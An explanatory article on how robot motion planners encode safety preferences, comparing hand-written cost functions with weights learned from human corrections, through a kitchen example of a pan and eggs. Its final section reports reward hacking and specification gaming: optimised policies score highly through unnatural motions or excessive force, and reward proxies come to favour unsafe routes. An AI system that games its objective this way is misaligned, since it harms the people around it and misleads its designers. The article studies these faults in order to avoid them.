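# Hand-written and learned safety preferences for robots

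## How a robot chooses a motion and where safety preferences enter

Safety preferences are people's judgements about how a robot should carry out a task to avoid hurting anyone or breaking anything. For instance, a robot should keep a full cup upright and should not carry heavy objects over fragile ones. An engineer can write a preference into the robot's software by hand, as a rule or a number, or the robot can learn it from people who correct its motions or choose between two of them. Either way, the preference has to affect how the robot's program chooses among the many motions that would complete the task.

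Suppose a robot arm at a kitchen table has picked up a cast-iron pan at the left end and has to set it down at the right end, one metre away. An open carton of eggs lies in the middle of the table, a laptop stands behind the eggs, and a person is chopping vegetables at the front edge. The arm can get the pan there by moving it straight across above the eggs, forward through the gap between the eggs and the person, or the long way round behind the laptop.

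### Finding a motion that hits nothing

The planner is the program that searches for a motion. It outputs a trajectory, the sequence of positions (waypoints) that the arm passes through between start and goal. Some engineers use "trajectory" only for a sequence that also fixes the speed at each point, but many papers use it more loosely.

Planning in ordinary three-dimensional space is awkward because an arm can hit things with its elbow as well as its hand. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual solution, which is to plan in the arm's configuration space. Seven angles fix the position of an arm with seven joints, so one point in a seven-dimensional space represents the whole arm. The combinations of angles at which any part of the arm would touch an obstacle form a forbidden region, and the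 planner looks for a path from start to goal that stays out of it. Once the arm has gripped the pan, the planner treats the pan as part of the arm.

No simple formula describes the edge of the forbidden region, so many planners probe it by trial. A widely used method, the rapidly-exploring random tree or RRT, grows a tree of arm positions outward from the start:

1. It picks a random point in the configuration space.
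2. It steers towards that point from a position already in the tree.
3. It checks the connecting move for collisions and adds the move to the tree if the way is clear.

The cycle repeats until a branch reaches the goal. According to Soleymanzadeh and colleagues, collision checks take up 90% of the computing time in this family of planners. The resulting path is often jerky and full of needless waypoints, so a second program usually shortens and smooths it.

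These computations determine whether the arm or its load touches anything. They represent the eggs as a shape with a position and a size, so a box of nails with the same dimensions would give the same results. A route that carries the pan five centimetres above the eggs therefore passes every check. It is also the shortest of the three routes, so a planner that favours short paths will tend to pick it. The route is careless because the pan could fall on the eggs if the grip slipped, but the geometry of the planned motion does not include that possibility.

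Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) worked at Cornell University with two-armed robots on household and grocery-checkout tasks. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, they started from the observation that most path planners concentrate on whether a trajectory is feasible and free of obstacles, while people want more than that. Their example is that a robot should move heavy items around fragile ones, not over them, even when the straight path is clear.

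### Scoring the motions that remain

To favour one collision-free trajectory over another, a planner needs a number for each. The usual recipe has two ingredients. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its length, the tilt of a cup or the distance to a laptop. A weight is a number that sets how much a feature counts. Multiply each feature by its weight, add up the results, and the sum is the trajectory's score:

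s = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ is the list of features and w is the list of weights. Engineers call the score linear because it is a weighted sum of the features.

Two features are enough to illustrate this in the kitchen. Let φ₁ be the number of waypoints, spaced ten centimetres apart, at which the pan is directly above the eggs, and let φ₂ be the length of the trajectory in metres. Lower values of both are better, so both weights are negative. We fix the weight on length at −1 and compare two weights on passing over the eggs.

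| Route | Waypoints above the eggs | Length (m) | Score with egg weight −0.3 | Score with egg weight −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | 3 | 1.0 | −1.9 | **−1.3** |
| Between the eggs and the person | 0 | 1.4 | **−1.4** | −1.4 |
| Behind the laptop | 0 | 2.1 | −2.1 | −2.1 |

The robot goes round the eggs when the weight is −0.3 but over them when it is −0.1, even though the formula still penalises passing over eggs. The weight sets how much extra travel the robot will accept to avoid each waypoint above the eggs, which is 30 centimetres at −0.3. The robot's choice changes at a weight of about −0.13, where the penalty for three waypoints above the eggs equals the penalty for the 40-centimetre detour that avoids them. People can agree that pans should not pass over eggs without having an opinion about that figure.

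A formula of this kind is a reward function when the robot maximises it and a cost function when the robot minimises it, and flipping the signs turns one into the other. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues use a cost function and define planning as a search for the motion with the smallest weighted sum of costs. There are two common ways to search, and both use the formula's score to choose a motion. One is to generate many trajectories and rank them. Jain and colleagues do this with an RRT, adding artificial obstacles so that the random search returns routes that really differ, and then sorting the routes by score. The other is to start from a single trajectory and keep changing it to lower its cost, as the optimisers CHOMP and TrajOpt do.

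Real studies use features much like those in the table. In a user study in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot carried a cup across a table, and participants corrected two features, the cup's orientation and its distance from the table. In an example in *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023), an arm moves a coffee cup, with features for staying close to the table top and for avoiding a laptop. In that example, the feature for a whole trajectory is a sum over its waypoints, just as the egg feature is a count.

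The Cornell system describes each object with yes-or-no attributes such as heavy, fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. A laptop counts as fragile and electronic, for example, and a glass table only as fragile. One feature is 1 when an object is vertically below the one the robot is carrying and 0 otherwise. Its weight depends on the attributes of both objects, so the same weight can apply to carrying a pan over eggs and a metal box over a glass table. Another 75 features describe the arm's posture, the tilt and swing of the carried object, and its clearance from nearby surfaces.

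A score can be nonlinear. In *Learning Cost Functions For Motion Planning From Human Preferences*, Gritsenko and Berenson suggest that people may judge motions by thresholds, so that any motion closer to obstacles than some distance is bad, and beyond a larger distance only speed matters. A weighted sum of distance and time cannot reproduce that pattern, so they used decision trees. Their opening example also shows why one set of weights rarely suits every task. Someone moving a mattress through a house cares about time and hardly minds brushing the walls, while someone moving a vase cares more about the distance to obstacles.

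### Limits, costs and personal preferences

Every term in the weighted sum can be traded off against the others, so engineers use hard constraints for requirements that should not be traded off. *PlaCo* (Duclusaud, Passault and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for robot planning and control, distinguishes hard from soft constraints in the standard way. The robot must satisfy a hard constraint exactly, and if two hard constraints contradict each other, the problem has no solution. The robot may violate a soft constraint, but doing so adds a penalty whose weight reflects how much the constraint matters. A soft constraint is therefore another weighted cost, and "soft cost" is the plainer name.

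*CORNAV* (2026), a navigation system for robots on building sites, uses both kinds on one map. Its planner marks hard zones as occupied, as it would a wall. In soft zones, it multiplies the normal penalty for crossing the ground by five, so the robot goes around when the detour has a lower total penalty and cuts through otherwise. When a hard zone covered the destination, the planner reported that no route existed, whereas a planner with only soft zones would have sent the robot in.

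In the kitchen, a sensible hard constraint is that the pan never comes within thirty centimetres of the person. Passing over the eggs is a soft cost with weight −0.3. When the person leans in to reach for the salt, the gap in front of the eggs becomes too narrow, and the constraint rules out the middle route in the table, whatever its score. The straight route scores −1.9 and the one behind the laptop −2.1, so the software, working as designed, sends the pan over the eggs. Whether the owner of the eggs would accept this depends on whether they meant "avoid this if you can" or "never do this", and people rarely specify which.

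The importance of a requirement also does not determine how an engineer encodes it. In Soleymanzadeh and colleagues' general formula for motion planning, even collision avoidance is a weighted cost. Jain and colleagues write that a robot should "strictly" keep a knife at a safe distance from people, but their system also encodes this preference through weights in a score.

Personal preferences are also different because they depend on whose wishes the robot is following. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for household manipulation, defines a preference as a constraint on how the robot reaches a goal that does not change the goal itself. For example, one owner wants a mug set down with its handle facing outward, and another does not care. In the kitchen, the person might dislike having the arm pass between them and the laptop screen, while someone else at the table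 might not notice.

*Coloring Between the Lines* (Silver, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that separates common requirements from personal ones. Engineers write the constraints that hold for everybody, such as avoiding collisions and staying within the arm's reach. These usually leave many acceptable solutions, and the robot learns to choose among them for the particular user. The paper's meal-assistance robot learns, among other things, how much of the user's view its arm may block. That requirement is personal and learned, but the planner enforces it as a constraint with a threshold. How strictly a requirement is enforced, whose it is and whether it was written by hand or learned can therefore vary independently.

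The rule about heavy and fragile things does not fit neatly into these categories. Nearly everyone shares it, so it is hardly a matter of taste. But an absolute ban would be too strict, because most people would allow exceptions, such as an empty carton or a pan held just above the table. Jain and colleagues class it with preferences that can be common to all users or vary with the user, task and surroundings.

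### Where the weights come from

The egg weight of −0.3 was arbitrary. In many working systems, an engineer picks such numbers in a similar way, watches what the robot does in a few test scenes and adjusts them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes this tuning for a home robot that has to balance its distance from ordinary objects, from fragile ones and from a person. A change that corrects the robot's behaviour in one room often makes it worse in another. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues list the need for hand-crafted cost functions as a limitation of trajectory optimisers.

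The alternative is to fit the weights to human judgements, so that the person doesn't have to specify any numbers. A person pushes the arm away from the laptop, or watches two motions and picks the better one, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the score agrees with that judgement. In the coffee-cup example from *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning*, corrections that move the cup further from the laptop raise the weight on distance to the laptop.

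Most real systems combine hand-written and learned parts. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a common arrangement in which the robot is given its features in advance and learns only the weights. A person must still choose the features, such as height above the eggs. The Cornell system also uses a hand-made list of attributes, with a standard planner to propose trajectories and learned weights to rank them. More generally, the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) notes that engineers often combine classical planners with learned modules for perception or planning.

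Some newer robots have no explicit score. They use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements, so there is no weight for an engineer to set. Preferences enter through the wording of the instruction and the demonstrations in the training data. Li and colleagues found that current models of this type followed stated preferences poorly without extra training, but could learn them from demonstrations. To check whether a robot had avoided an object as instructed, however, they measured the distance between the object and the robot's trajectory, which is a hand-written feature.

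People hold some preferences firmly but find them hard to write down, like the one about the eggs. It is an open question whether rules and weights set by a person capture such a preference better than ones an algorithm fits to people's choices. Nobody can observe the score a person would give to a motion. Jain and colleagues assume that each user has such a score and that it shows only in the user's choices between trajectories. A fair test therefore needs human ratings of trajectories that neither method has used. The Cornell group collected such ratings to compare its learned planner with a hand-coded one.

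## What makes a safety preference hard to write down

The Cornell group's case for learning starts from what an engineer can know in advance. Jain and colleagues argue that it is often difficult to spell out or foresee preferences about trajectories before knowing a robot's surroundings and its job, which in their view makes it infeasible to build them into a planner by hand. With the unstated steps filled in, the argument looks like this:

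1. What makes a trajectory good depends on where people use the robot and what they use it for.
2. Engineers write the planner before they know either.
3. Nobody can write a preference down without knowing the circumstances it depends on.
4. Engineers therefore cannot write these preferences into the planner in advance.

Premise 2 is true of a robot that a company sells to thousands of households, but not of a machine that works on one site, where people do write such rules. Cranes in nuclear power stations lift heavy loads near used fuel, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in its summary *Item A-36* that a large object falling on the fuel could release more radiation than the limits allow. In 1980 the NRC issued guidelines under which plants define safe paths so that "to the extent practical" nobody carries a heavy load over or near the fuel. The alternatives include mechanical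 stops or electrical interlocks that keep the load away, a lifting system that no single failure can defeat, or a calculation showing that a drop would have acceptable consequences. These guidelines are a hand-written version of the heavy-over-fragile preference, including its exceptions. The NRC had one advantage over a robot's programmer, because a trained crane operator can work out what "practical" means.

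Premise 3 is weaker still, because a rule can refer to kinds of things instead of particular places. "Keep a knife half a metre away from any person" works in kitchens its author has never seen, as long as the robot can recognise knives and people. Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, repeat the Cornell argument and add that an engineer would also need to know who the robot will work with. They then choose four features by hand from earlier research, partly because these features depend little on the particular scene: height above the table, distance to an obstacle, the side on which the robot passes it, and speed. So they anticipate what users will care about, and leave users to show how much each feature matters and in which direction.

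### Five different difficulties

The argument therefore proves less than it seems to, but people do struggle to write some preferences down. "Hard to specify" runs together at least five reasons why:

- Nobody thought of the case. An engineer who never imagined a robot clearing up after a birthday party writes no rule about lit candles.
- The words have no agreed measurement. Scales give a weight in kilograms, but they don't show where "heavy" begins, and no household instrument measures fragility.
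- The preference competes with other aims, such as finishing quickly, and someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other.
- The preference has exceptions that depend on the context.
- People want different things.

Some preferences avoid nearly all of these. Jain and colleagues hand-coded one of them, keeping a glass of water upright, into the planner that they compared with their learned one. They describe the rule against moving heavy objects over fragile ones as difficult to specify. In pseudocode, the rule for the glass could be:

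```
if the load is an open container of liquid and the task is not pouring:
    reject any trajectory that tilts it by more than 20 degrees
```

Once the robot has a firm grip on the glass, it can compute the tilt from its own joint angles. In a straight-sided glass 7 centimetres wide, with the water 2 centimetres below the rim, the water reaches the rim when the tangent of the tilt is 2 ÷ 3.5, which is a tilt of about 30 degrees. A limit of 20 degrees leaves some room for sloshing. Pouring is the main exception, and the robot can identify it from its assigned task. Hardly anyone likes spilt water, so an engineer can usually write this rule once and leave it unchanged. It can still conflict with other aims in a cramped scene. Jain and colleagues illustrate one in which the arm must either twist into an awkward posture or tilt the cup.

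### Writing the rule and repairing it

The rule about heavy and fragile things looks just as short:

```
for each waypoint in the trajectory:
    for each object directly below the load:
        if heavy(load) and fragile(object):
            reject the trajectory
```

The first difficulty is defining `heavy` and `fragile`, which must return yes or no. The nuclear guidelines define a heavy load as one that weighs more than a fuel assembly and its handling tool, which came to 2,750 pounds at one plant. That plant used a stricter limit because even lighter loads can hit with a lot of energy. The NRC also recommended separate work on small loads near the fuel. Weight alone was therefore not enough to identify the dangerous loads, even in a building where engineers know every load.

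"Fragile" is harder to write down because it covers several properties. *Soft Gripping* (2023), a study of how to specify trustworthy robot grippers for groceries, separates soft fragile items such as cake and strawberries from hard fragile ones such as eggs and light bulbs. Steady pressure ruins a cake, while an egg can bear some pressure but cracks when knocked.

One way around the missing unit is to ask people for comparisons. For *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), 573 crowd-workers labelled household objects, comparing them in pairs for properties such as mass and fragility. Three people answered each question. Across all properties, at least two agreed on 93.7% of questions, and all three agreed on 58.1%. People therefore share a rough but not precise sense of these words. *Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (2026) also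 ranks objects by mass and fragility using pairwise comparisons, but a language model made the comparisons. A ranking for fragility puts the wine glass above the mug, but someone still has to choose where "fragile" starts.

Suppose somebody has chosen both thresholds. The rule then meets a glass table. The Cornell labels mark it as fragile, which is fair, since a falling pan could shatter it. But a glass table exists to have things on it. If the pan starts and ends on the table, every trajectory passes above something fragile, so the rule rejects them all and the robot never moves. Replacing the ban with a penalty helps only partly. The robot can now complete the task, but it gains score by taking the pan off the edge of the table as soon as it can and carrying it over the floor, or over somebody's lap. A better repair exempts surfaces that can take the load, provided that the load stays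 low:

```
        if heavy(load) and fragile(object):
            if not (made_to_hold_things(object) and height(load, object) < 5 cm):
                reject the trajectory
```

This needs a new attribute and a new number, and it fails on a stack of plates. Ten dinner plates are heavy and ceramic is fragile, but people put one stack on top of another whenever they empty a dishwasher. A plate is made to hold other plates but not things in general, and few people would rest a cast-iron pan on the top one. The exemption therefore has to depend on both objects, as in `made_to_hold(object, load)`. An engineer who covers a thousand objects then has to label a million ordered pairs instead of a thousand single objects.

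If the eggs are instead in a rigid plastic case, they are just as fragile and still directly below the pan, but the case would protect them. The rule could check whatever the load would hit first, but a falling pan would go straight through a cardboard carton. The engineer therefore needs to compare the container's strength with the force of the impact. The robot's camera also shows only a closed box, so the robot may be unable to tell whether there are eggs inside.

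Finally, let the load be a floor cushion that weighs as much as the pan. It is heavy and the glass dish below it is fragile, so the rule sends the cushion on a detour, although dropping it would probably do no harm. In the original sentence, "heavy" stood in for "likely to do damage if it fell". Writing that directly gives a version that can handle all four counterexamples:

```
for each waypoint in the trajectory:
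    target = the first thing the load would hit if the grip failed here
    if expected_damage(load, target, height) > limit:
        reject the trajectory
```

The rule is short again only because `expected_damage` now contains all the difficult parts. To fill it in, an engineer would need to know what the objects are made of, what is inside them, how they break and how much each kind of breakage matters to the owner. The owner's opinion also determines `limit`.

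### Carrying over and setting on top

The Cornell example is about carrying a heavy object over a fragile one. The danger is that the robot will drop the heavy object, which is unlikely. Placing a heavy object on a fragile one, however, puts weight on it every time, even if the robot makes no mistakes.

A little physics shows how far apart the two risks are. When an object of mass m falls from height h and comes to rest over a distance d, the average force on whatever stops it is

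F = mg(1 + h/d)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Let the pan and the cushion each weigh 3 kilograms and fall 30 centimetres onto a glass dish. If the iron stops within 2 millimetres, the average force is about 4,400 newtons. If the cushion gives by 10 centimetres, it is about 120 newtons. Set down gently, each presses on the dish with the same 29 newtons. Softness and height therefore make a large difference to a rule about carrying, while a rule about setting down needs the weight, what lies underneath and how the weight is spread.

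*PhysCaP* (2026) includes a grocery-packing test in which a robot has to measure the mass and stiffness of four cubes that stand for groceries. The heavy, soft cube, which represents flour or minced meat, belongs in the middle of the bag, where it won't get squashed too much or crush the lighter items. So a programmer who exempts soft loads from the carrying rule should not copy that exemption into the packing rule.

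Researchers have written packing rules by hand at several levels of detail. *Elephants Don't Pack Groceries* (2020) labels every item heavy or light and states the goal as a logical condition that heavy items are at the bottom of the box and light ones are on top of them. The rule is explicit but ignores fragility. If a box of eggs and a jar of olives are both labeled light, the rule allows the jar to go on top of the eggs.

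Pan, Cheah and colleagues (2025), in *OPA-Pack*, add fragility. Each time the robot places an item, their formula charges a penalty equal to the item's weight multiplied by the number of fragile objects underneath. The robot learns to pack by trial and error in simulation, where it maximises

R = θC − λR_frg − βR_avd

Here C is how compactly the box is filled, R_frg is the penalty for placing load on fragile objects, and R_avd is the penalty for putting incompatible items, such as household chemicals and food, close together. The designers choose the three weights θ, λ and β. In simulation, the load on fragile objects was 29.4% lower than with a baseline that ignored object properties, while compactness fell only from 0.420 to 0.413. A hand-written penalty can therefore help protect fragile objects with little loss of compactness. But the designers told the robot to reduce much the same quantity,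 so the improvement doesn't show that people would like the result.

Pan and colleagues' table of materials marks glass and ceramic as fragile, so their formula penalizes stacking plates. The first plate in a stack adds no penalty, the second adds one plate's weight, and the third adds two, so a stack of six has a total penalty of fifteen plate weights. Spreading the plates across the bottom of the box adds no penalty. A robot that follows the formula therefore has a reason to avoid stacking plates, which most households do every day.

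*iPack* (Blei, Krawez and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by working with pairs of items. For each new set of groceries, a language model lists every pair in which placing one item on top of the other could damage the lower one. The planner then searches for a compact arrangement that never puts a listed pair in the forbidden order. The list can leave out plates on plates. The format is still coarse, because the planner forbids a listed pair whenever the two items overlap when seen from above, even if a sturdy box between them takes the weight.

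To test the result, Blei and colleagues also ran a web poll in which 84 people gave their preferred packing order for pairs drawn from 14 kinds of groceries, 8,820 pairs in all. They counted a violation when a robot stacked two items in an order that people clearly disfavoured. Over ten simulated trials with nine items each, the planner averaged 0.2 violations per box with the list and 2.4 without it. Once the list is filled in, then, an ordinary hard constraint captures much of what people want. Blei and colleagues say that writing packing rules by hand is infeasible because shops sell such a variety of goods. That is a problem of labour, and it leaves open whether a person with enough time could write an equally good list.

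### The objection that one weight is enough

The strongest objection to the Cornell argument is that the rule against carrying a heavy load above a fragile object is easy to write by hand once objects are labelled "heavy" and "fragile". The rule is then a single weight in the Cornell group's own model, and an engineer can set that weight to a large negative number.

Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, assume complete knowledge of the scene for every algorithm they compare, so whoever coded the manual planner could have used the labels too. They also foresaw the case, since their introduction states the preference in one sentence, without mentioning any particular kitchen or shop.

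The objection is right that an engineer can express the preference by hand. But the engineer still has to choose the number, and in the kitchen example −0.3 and −0.1 send the pan along different routes. The number also has to work alongside many others. Jain and colleagues' six example labels make 36 ordered pairs, and with four features for each pair the model has 144 weights for interactions between objects. The features for posture and movement add another 75. Choosing 219 weights that together give sensible motions is much harder than typing in one, and this is probably the best defence of the phrase "difficult to specify".

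Learning the weights also does not supply missing labels. In the Cornell scheme, a glass table and an open carton of eggs may both have "fragile" as their only label. The part of the score that deals with pairs of objects then gives the same result for a pan held at the same distance from either one. The features for height above nearby surfaces might make up some of the difference, but no value of the heavy-over-fragile weight can separate the table from the eggs, whether a person types it in or an algorithm fits it to a thousand corrections. Somebody would have to add a label such as "made to hold things".

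### Where human judgements could help

Human judgements help most when a preference competes with other aims. The owner of the eggs can't say whether the weight should be −0.3 or −0.1, but can look at two trajectories and pick one. If they prefer the route between the eggs and the person over the straight route, the weight must be stronger than −0.13, where the robot's choice changed in the kitchen example. If they also prefer the straight route over the long way behind the laptop, they have refused an extra 1.1 metres of travel to avoid three waypoints above the eggs, so avoiding each one is worth less than 37 centimetres of travel to them. If their preferences fit the weighted sum, these two answers place the weight between −0.13 and −0.37.

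People's judgements can only partly help a robot apply words that have no agreed measurement, such as "fragile". People can rank objects by fragility, and their choices between trajectories can show where "too fragile to pass over" begins. Once a robot has picked up an object, measuring its weight, as the robot in *PhysCaP* does, can work better than relying on people's judgements. A person looking at a closed carton may know no more than the robot about whether it contains eggs.

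Where people differ, the robot can ask the person it works for, but it is less clear how much they differ. In the Cornell study, five people trained a grocery robot and then rated their own results and each other's on a five-point scale. The two ratings differed by 0.6 points on average, which Jain and colleagues call a marginal difference. Two of the five rated the others' trajectories higher than their own, but five people is a very small sample. In a larger study, Hertel, Nguyen and Cabrera had twenty participants explore how a robot arm should move in several household tasks. According to ELSP's news release, *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration* (2026), preferences varied between people and between tasks. People also wanted the robot to move much more smoothly than they had moved it themselves, so copying their demonstrations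 would not have given them the motion they preferred.

However, smoothness is more a matter of taste than of safety. Two people can disagree about how gracefully a robot should load a dishwasher and still agree about how it should handle pans and eggs. They are more likely to disagree about safety margins, such as how high a pan may pass above a glass table. *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptable Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (de Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz, 2025) points out that preferences also change and may depend on context, which a fixed reward function handles badly whether a person wrote it or an algorithm learned it.

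Exceptions that depend on context are harder to handle. A person who sees the rigid egg case will let the pan pass over it but will stop the pan above an open carton. If the robot has a feature for the rigid case, it learns the exception from these judgements. If it doesn't, the judgements look contradictory, and a single weight fitted to both will come out somewhere in the middle, too strict for the case and possibly too lenient for the carton. More judgements from the same person won't fix that, although an engineer might notice a pattern in the contradictions and realize that a feature is missing.

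A person can object to a motion on sight, even if nobody predicted it and they can't state the rule it breaks. Records of human behaviour can also contain such unstated knowledge. *HERB* (2025) describes a packing robot that takes its packing order from a model of sequences in which people packed objects, partly to exploit preferences that nobody has spelled out. Human judgement is especially useful for carrying. A robot could carry a pan over the eggs a hundred times without dropping it, and those results would give no evidence against the route. Someone watching would object the first time, because they can imagine the drop. This judgement helps only if the person is watching or has already looked at a similar motion. If the first dangerous case comes up when the robot is alone in the kitchen, it has only its existing features and weights to go on.

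## How hand-written reward and cost functions go wrong

A robot's hand-written reward or cost function may lack a feature that matters, or its weights may work in one room but not in another. It may reward something that only resembles what people want. The engineer may also have tuned it until it worked well with one algorithm, so that it fails with another.

Most research on these faults concerns reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a reward for each one and learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as it can. The examples are usually simulated cars and small grid worlds rather than robot arms in kitchens, but they are relevant to motion planning because a planner's cost function can have the same faults.

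### A missing feature

Suppose somebody puts a lit candle in the gap between the eggs and the person. The planner treats the candle as an obstacle and passes just above it. The kitchen score depends only on the number of waypoints above the eggs and the metres travelled, so the middle route still scores −1.4. The robot takes that route and moves its plastic-covered arm over the flame. Leaving candles out of the score has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero.

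A reward function for driving has many more features that a designer could leave out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight kinds, including progress, collisions, fuel use, obeying the law and the passengers' experience. A reward that counts progress but ignores passengers gives the car no reason to avoid hard acceleration. Official measures such as miles per collision cover only two of the eight.

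An unfamiliar object can also get a weight that nobody intended. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that should reach a target and keep off the grass. She trains its vision on grass and dirt and never thinks of lava. When the robot meets lava, its vision program produces a meaningless classification, so the lava gets an arbitrary score and the robot may drive into it. A kitchen robot could make the same mistake with a porcelain bowl painted to look like wood.

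### Weights that suit one kitchen

Even when a reward or cost function has the right features, its weights have to work in every room. Suppose the owner of three kitchens would accept the same detour in all of them, about 30 centimetres for each waypoint above the eggs that the robot avoids.

| Kitchen | Waypoints above the eggs on the direct route | Extra length of the detour | What the owner wants | Egg weights that work |
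|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0.4 m | Detour | Stronger than −0.13 |
| Second | 2 | 0.5 m | Detour | Stronger than −0.25 |
| Third | 1 | 0.4 m | Direct route | Weaker than −0.40 |

An engineer who tests only in the first kitchen might settle on a weight of −0.2, which fails in the second. Changing it to −0.5 works in the second kitchen but fails in the third. Only weights between −0.25 and −0.40 work in all three. An engineer tuning one weight will find that range in a few attempts, but the Cornell model has 219 weights to tune.

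Ratner and colleagues tested whether people set weights better when they consider one scene at a time. Thirty people set weights for a grid world, and 60 set them for a simulated seven-joint arm near a person, a vase and a table. Each participant used sliders to choose a single set of weights for all the scenes together and, separately, to choose a set for each scene. A program then combined the per-scene sets by looking for weights that would give a high score to the behavior each set had produced in its own scene.

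Across the two studies, working scene by scene took 51.4% less time on average and produced 69.8% less regret in new scenes. Regret measures how far the robot's trajectory falls short of the best one under the true reward. In follow-up grid-world experiments, the advantage largely disappeared when every scene contained all five types of terrain, since participants then had to balance everything at once. Participants also had an easier job than most engineers, because the software showed them the trajectory to reproduce, whereas a real designer first has to decide what the robot ought to do.

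### Rewards that favour a crash

Weights can also be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. One of their simple checks of the rewards compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Nearly everybody would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both scores for nine of the ten papers, and in seven of those, the car that crashed scored higher.

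A reward can rank those two drives correctly and still accept far too much risk. To measure this, Knox and colleagues look for the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy example in which the total reward for a drive is 10 for arriving safely, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. Driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked as long as fewer than one trip in six ends in a crash, even though a penalty five times as large as the reward for arriving might have looked cautious.

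Knox and colleagues roughly estimated how often drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States crash. Even under the strictest of the nine published reward functions, a driver could crash 2,000 times that often and still be acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing video game, where a crash matters less.

Researchers have a reason to keep crash penalties small. A program that is learning to drive crashes constantly at first, and with a realistic penalty it may learn never to leave its parking space. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to the realistic level as the driving improves. An engineer writing costs for a motion planner doesn't face this problem, because the planner computes its route in advance instead of learning by crashing.

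### High scores for the wrong behaviour

The number of waypoints above the eggs is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the danger to the eggs. In the kitchen example, the waypoints are ten centimetres apart. Suppose a programmer later spaces them a tenth of a second apart instead. If the cast-iron pan moves at one metre per second, three waypoints fall above the eggs, but at three metres per second only one does. The fast route over the eggs now scores −1.3 and the careful route scores −1.4, so the robot takes the fast route.

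Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming. DeepMind (2020) attributes it to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm, which has optimized the reward it was given.

One common source of error is reward shaping, in which designers add rewards for behaviour that usually helps, to guide the program before it reaches the goal. Knox and colleagues found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 driving papers. Some designers rewarded staying near the centre of the lane, and one group penalised changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues repeat the standard textbook advice to reward outcomes and let the program work out how to achieve them.

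That advice is hard to apply to the eggs. The planner's model doesn't include the pan falling, so a penalty for broken eggs changes nothing unless the engineer also supplies the chance of a drop. Say the eggs cost $4 and the robot drops its load once in 10,000 crossings. Each crossing then costs 0.04 cents in expected damage. If the detour takes one second and the robot's time is worth $3.60 an hour, the detour costs 0.1 cents. Under a reward that counted only these outcomes, the robot would carry the pan over the eggs. Many people would still object, perhaps because they dislike cleaning up egg or doubt the drop rate. For such a preference, the engineer may have to keep the route itself in the score and accept that it is a proxy.

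Rewards that come with public benchmarks have loopholes too. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) uses the benchmarks' own reward functions to score simulated robots that had learned from rewards written by language models. Of 67 policies for a humanoid robot, nine earned more than 75% on the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural. This is weak evidence, because there were only two raters and both had co-written the paper. Two motions that the researchers scripted by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place, scored about as well as the nine policies. In another task, a robot that had to scratch a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

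### Tuning until one algorithm behaves

Engineers catch many loopholes by watching the robot and changing the reward. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the ten driving papers they reviewed, and suspect that this kind of tuning had removed them. All eight groups that described their design process had written a weighted sum, then adjusted its weights or features until the car drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully specified the problem, including details such as the length of a time step.

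Tuning can fit the reward to the particular planner in use at the time. Suppose the kitchen planner starts from a straight line and improves it in small steps. With an egg weight of −0.3, it gets stuck on a route above the eggs, so the engineer changes the weight to −2 and the planner goes round them. Later, somebody installs a planner that compares all possible routes. With the weight still at −2, the new planner will accept six metres of extra travel to avoid three waypoints above the eggs. If something blocks the shorter detours, the robot can end up carrying the pan through the living room.

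*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) studied this effect, which it calls reward function overfitting. In a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The experiments used a game called Hungry Thirsty, in which a simulated creature moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is for the creature to be free of hunger for as many of its 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. A reward function for the game is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

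A reward function that works well with one training setup may work poorly with another. Booth and colleagues trained a learning program with each of 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by the creature's success during training. Then they changed one setting and ranked them again. Identical rankings would have a correlation of 1. Changing the discount factor, which controls how much later rewards count, gave correlations of 0.04 to 0.12, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms using 107 reward functions that people had written, and the highest correlation between any two algorithms' rankings was 0.25.

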